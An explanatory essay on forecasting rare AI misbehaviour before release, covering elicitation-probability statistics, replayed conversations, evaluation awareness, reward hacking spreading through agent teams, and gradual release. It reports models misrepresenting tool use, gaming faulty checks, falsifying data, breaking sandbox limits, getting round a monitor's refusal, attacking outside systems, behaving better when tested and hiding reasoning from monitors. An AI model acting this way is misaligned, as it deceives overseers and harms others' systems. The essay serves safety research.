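Counting failures discards information, because two prompts that both drew a harmless reply may not be equally safe. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and grant it the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They can measure even tiny probabilities without sampling, by choosing one harmful sentence and multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to its successive tokens.

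Much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them. Jones and colleagues estimate what it missed with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

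−ln Q(n) = c / n^b,

and they find the constants b and c from the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four, and under the formula it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should then produce the behaviour more than about once in 460 tries, and one in 100,000 more than about once in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts without a failure could therefore forecast failures among a larger number of prompts.

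To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

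Small probabilities also add up. If an attacker tries 500,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is over 99%. Forecasts of this combined risk based on 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The method compared less favourably with the simple bell-curve forecast when the users meant no harm. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions with which a company sets up a model, for jobs such as sales or medical assistant. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer would let it gain power, avoid being switched off, or copy itself elsewhere. In the cases that matter most, where no tested system prompt had made the bad answer more likely than the other, the method's forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.14 on average, against 0.18 for the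 bell curve. A model's choice between two written answers may be a poor guide to what it does when it has real tools.

The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, because checking a forecast about a billion requests would require running a billion requests. A bigger limitation is that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when a prompt fails and customers find new uses for a new model.

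### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make test inputs realistic is to take them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took people's conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then labelled each new reply for kinds of misbehaviour, such as the unreleased model lying about which tools it had used. The share of replies with a given label was the forecast of how often that behaviour would occur after release. Once the model was released, they checked the forecasts by applying the same labels to real conversations.

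OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual safety tests, which consist of prompts that earlier models had handled badly, predicted it correctly in 7 of 13.

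The researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although they had adjusted the method after the model's release. Replay did about as well as simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was also more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer learns which behaviours those are only after the release.

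The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. A faithful replay would have reproduced the real rates, but this one didn't, probably because it ran on different software from the version that served customers. Without such mismatches, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what people asked mattered less than the differences between the replay environment and the real one.

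Coding agents are harder to replay because their next input depends on files, servers and websites. Running an untested model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the second model the project's files, the original run, a store of past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

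Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference this large would hardly ever arise by chance. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. OpenAI also cautions that its engineers' tasks differ from the public's.

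Outsiders have no access to such traffic. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts based on WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given way.

Replay is a form of sampling, so it can't reliably find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

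### Asking a model what it would do

A developer could also ask the model to predict its own behaviour. In 2024 Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained several models to predict simple features of their own replies, such as a particular letter, without writing the replies out. Llama 3 70B predicted 48.5% of these features correctly. GPT-4o, a generally stronger model that they had trained on records of Llama's behaviour, correctly predicted 31.8% of Llama's features. Llama apparently had some information about its own tendencies that GPT-4o did not get from the records.

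One explanation is that the model silently works out its reply and then reads off the letter, which would be exact simulation on a very small scale. That would fit their finding that the models failed to predict themselves on more complex tasks. Self-prediction also has a weakness in safety work, because a developer who worries that a model is deceptive can't put much trust in its own account of what it would do.

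### Tests that models recognise

Most tests, unlike exact replays of real use, contain made-up inputs, and details such as an invented company, a suspiciously convenient password or an exam-style question can reveal that they are tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test may not predict its behaviour in real use.

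Williams and colleagues measured how visible the difference is to GPT-5.2. They showed the model complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written before replying for signs that it was thinking about being tested for good behaviour, or about how someone would grade or monitor it:

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions grading or monitoring |
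|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real use | 5.1% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

So replay largely avoids the problem for ordinary conversations. The classification figures make the other tests look worse than they are, because GPT-5.2 was asked directly about complete records. Even so, GPT-5.2 clearly could have used the difference.

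There is some evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an Anthropic experiment on that 2025 model, which remarked on being tested in about 13% of cases. When researchers suppressed the parts of its internal activity that represented suspicious or fake content, the model mentioned tests much less and sometimes misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement.

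Awareness of being tested has since grown. According to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked this awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older Claude models. These figures aren't comparable with the 13%, which measures something different. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

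Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in more than 1,800 scenarios, run in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed environment for running code). Mythos 5.2 tried to access credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 more often suspects it is being tested, which makes its conduct in real use harder to predict. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests, and nobody can say how much.

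Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them. Then only 5,000 of 10,000 clean runs count as evidence, and the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000, provided that the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical of real use. If the model recognises every test, the runs give no bound.

OpenAI reports that the safety lab Apollo Research did not consider GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time for testing. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning contained references to being tested in 41% of samples, and in 51% when it reasoned for as long as possible.

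One remedy is to discard the runs in which a model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this with its replayed coding tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic has found Claude Mythos 5 sometimes does.

A model that suspects it is being tested might also behave worse, because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by slipping malicious code into other people's software projects. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might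 be simulated, so the test may overstate what it would do to real systems. But the institute notes that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted out of bounds.

OpenAI had built a similar test of its own, in which a model stuck on a nearly impossible hacking exercise could steal the answer from a computer it had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. Someone who had seen only this test would not have expected the 60 attacks in the other test.

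### The same model in different company

Even if no model could recognise a test, the result would cover only the kinds of input history in the test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much this history can matter when agents work in teams. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one automatic check was faulty. Correct code failed that check, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

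When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file showing what its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the checks had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model's weights were the same throughout. A developer who tested the agents only one at a time would have underestimated the cheating rate among those who saw an accepted cheat by a factor of about 13.

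Much smaller changes also had large effects. Among agents that worked alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they received one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible checks is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but this helped less than one might expect. The other agents could still see the cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 cheated afterwards. Vaid thinks that an accepted cheat may act as permission, but also that any visible cheat shows an agent a method that works. The second explanation fits this result better, since nearly all the cheats had been rejected. Warnings were more effective. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but 12 did so after an honest agent had posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning.

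Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, 30% of agents were cheating after three more rounds. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

When misbehaviour spreads like this, failures come in clusters, and the rule of three no longer applies to individual agents. Suppose a developer runs about 10,000 agents in 39 separate networks and none of them cheats. Because the agents in a network influence one another, the developer has only 39 independent observations and cannot rule out a chance of about 7% that the next network will have an outbreak.

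The experiments used only one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid supplied the first cheat. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which puts its rate of copying in that situation below about 3.5%. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Opus model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a ranking of models from one setting may not hold in another.

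### What training carries over

Developers retrain their models every few months, and they have to guess how the new training will change behaviour in situations it didn't include. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The resulting model also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AIs should enslave people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of these questions, and the original GPT-4o never did.

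Good behaviour can spread in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reported that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training it on cases like those in the test also improved its score, but separate audits showed no improvement. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the training resembled the test. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

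OpenAI guarded against this by writing some of its tests for Astra after training had finished. In one test, a safety monitor had just refused the model permission to run a command. Astra never tried to get round the refusal, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5% of runs. In another, the model met an ordinary error message such as "access denied", and Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, against 64% for Sol. Astra behaved better than Sol in both tests, but nobody could have guessed the rates in one test from those in the other, even though a person might think both measure respect for restrictions.

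### Whether testing and gradual release are enough

OpenAI responds to these difficulties by expecting surprises and releasing models gradually. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long tasks that OpenAI first gave to a limited group of its own staff. Working for longer gives such a model more chances to go wrong. If it has a one in 10,000 chance of taking a bad action at each step, it has nearly a 10% chance of taking at least one in a thousand steps. The staff saw kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, and the company withdrew the model. It then turned the failures into new tests, improved the training, added monitoring of whole tasks, and restored limited access. This is good evidence for gradual release, because OpenAI found the problems while few people were using the model and it could still be withdrawn.

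*The limited upside of interpretability* supports the same approach with a theoretical argument that an advanced AI and its surroundings will probably be computationally irreducible together, as ecosystems seem to be. If so, the most efficient way to predict the AI is to run it in its exact environment. The paper therefore favours work on making experiments safer, on the model of high-security laboratories for dangerous viruses. A commenter replied that people don't need every detail. For instance, they might learn something vital without a full run by finding a part of the AI that checks whether it is still in a training sandbox. The irreducibility argument also rests on an analogy, since nobody has proved irreducibility even for Rule 30.

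Critics of gradual release can accept all this and still object that some failures are too harmful to learn from. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million uses, and the company notices the first case and stops the release at once. Gradual release then allows about one failure, which is acceptable if the failure is a mishandled refund but terrible if it is an engineered epidemic.

The company also has to notice what its models do. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some relevant ones. Those came to light in August and contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least half a year even though it happened during the company's own tests and was fully recorded.

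The incidents also changed Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published six days before the disclosure, had cited the company's assessment that Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, posed "very low" alignment risk. In its next assessment, for the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised the risk of catastrophic harm to "low" and gave the incidents as the reason. A one-step change on a verbal scale is hard to check against events, unlike a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000.

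Monitoring may also get harder. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote.

thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, worries about the habit of judging each model by how it differs from the last. Anthropic's risk reports take the previous argument for safety and ask what has changed. If each change looks small, the company may go on repeating an argument that no longer holds. thezvi also doubts that slowly rising scores on tests of biological knowledge would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. This is a judgement about Anthropic's methods, and it doesn't show that such a jump is near.

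Jones and colleagues suggest that a company could get a warning before the first failure by measuring the elicitation probabilities of real requests during a gradual release and watching the highest ones. If these rose from one in a million to one in 10,000 as use grew, the company could stop the release before anyone received the dangerous reply. This would work for behaviours that someone has thought to measure and that gradually become more likely. It would give no warning about a model that behaves perfectly until a particular opportunity arises.
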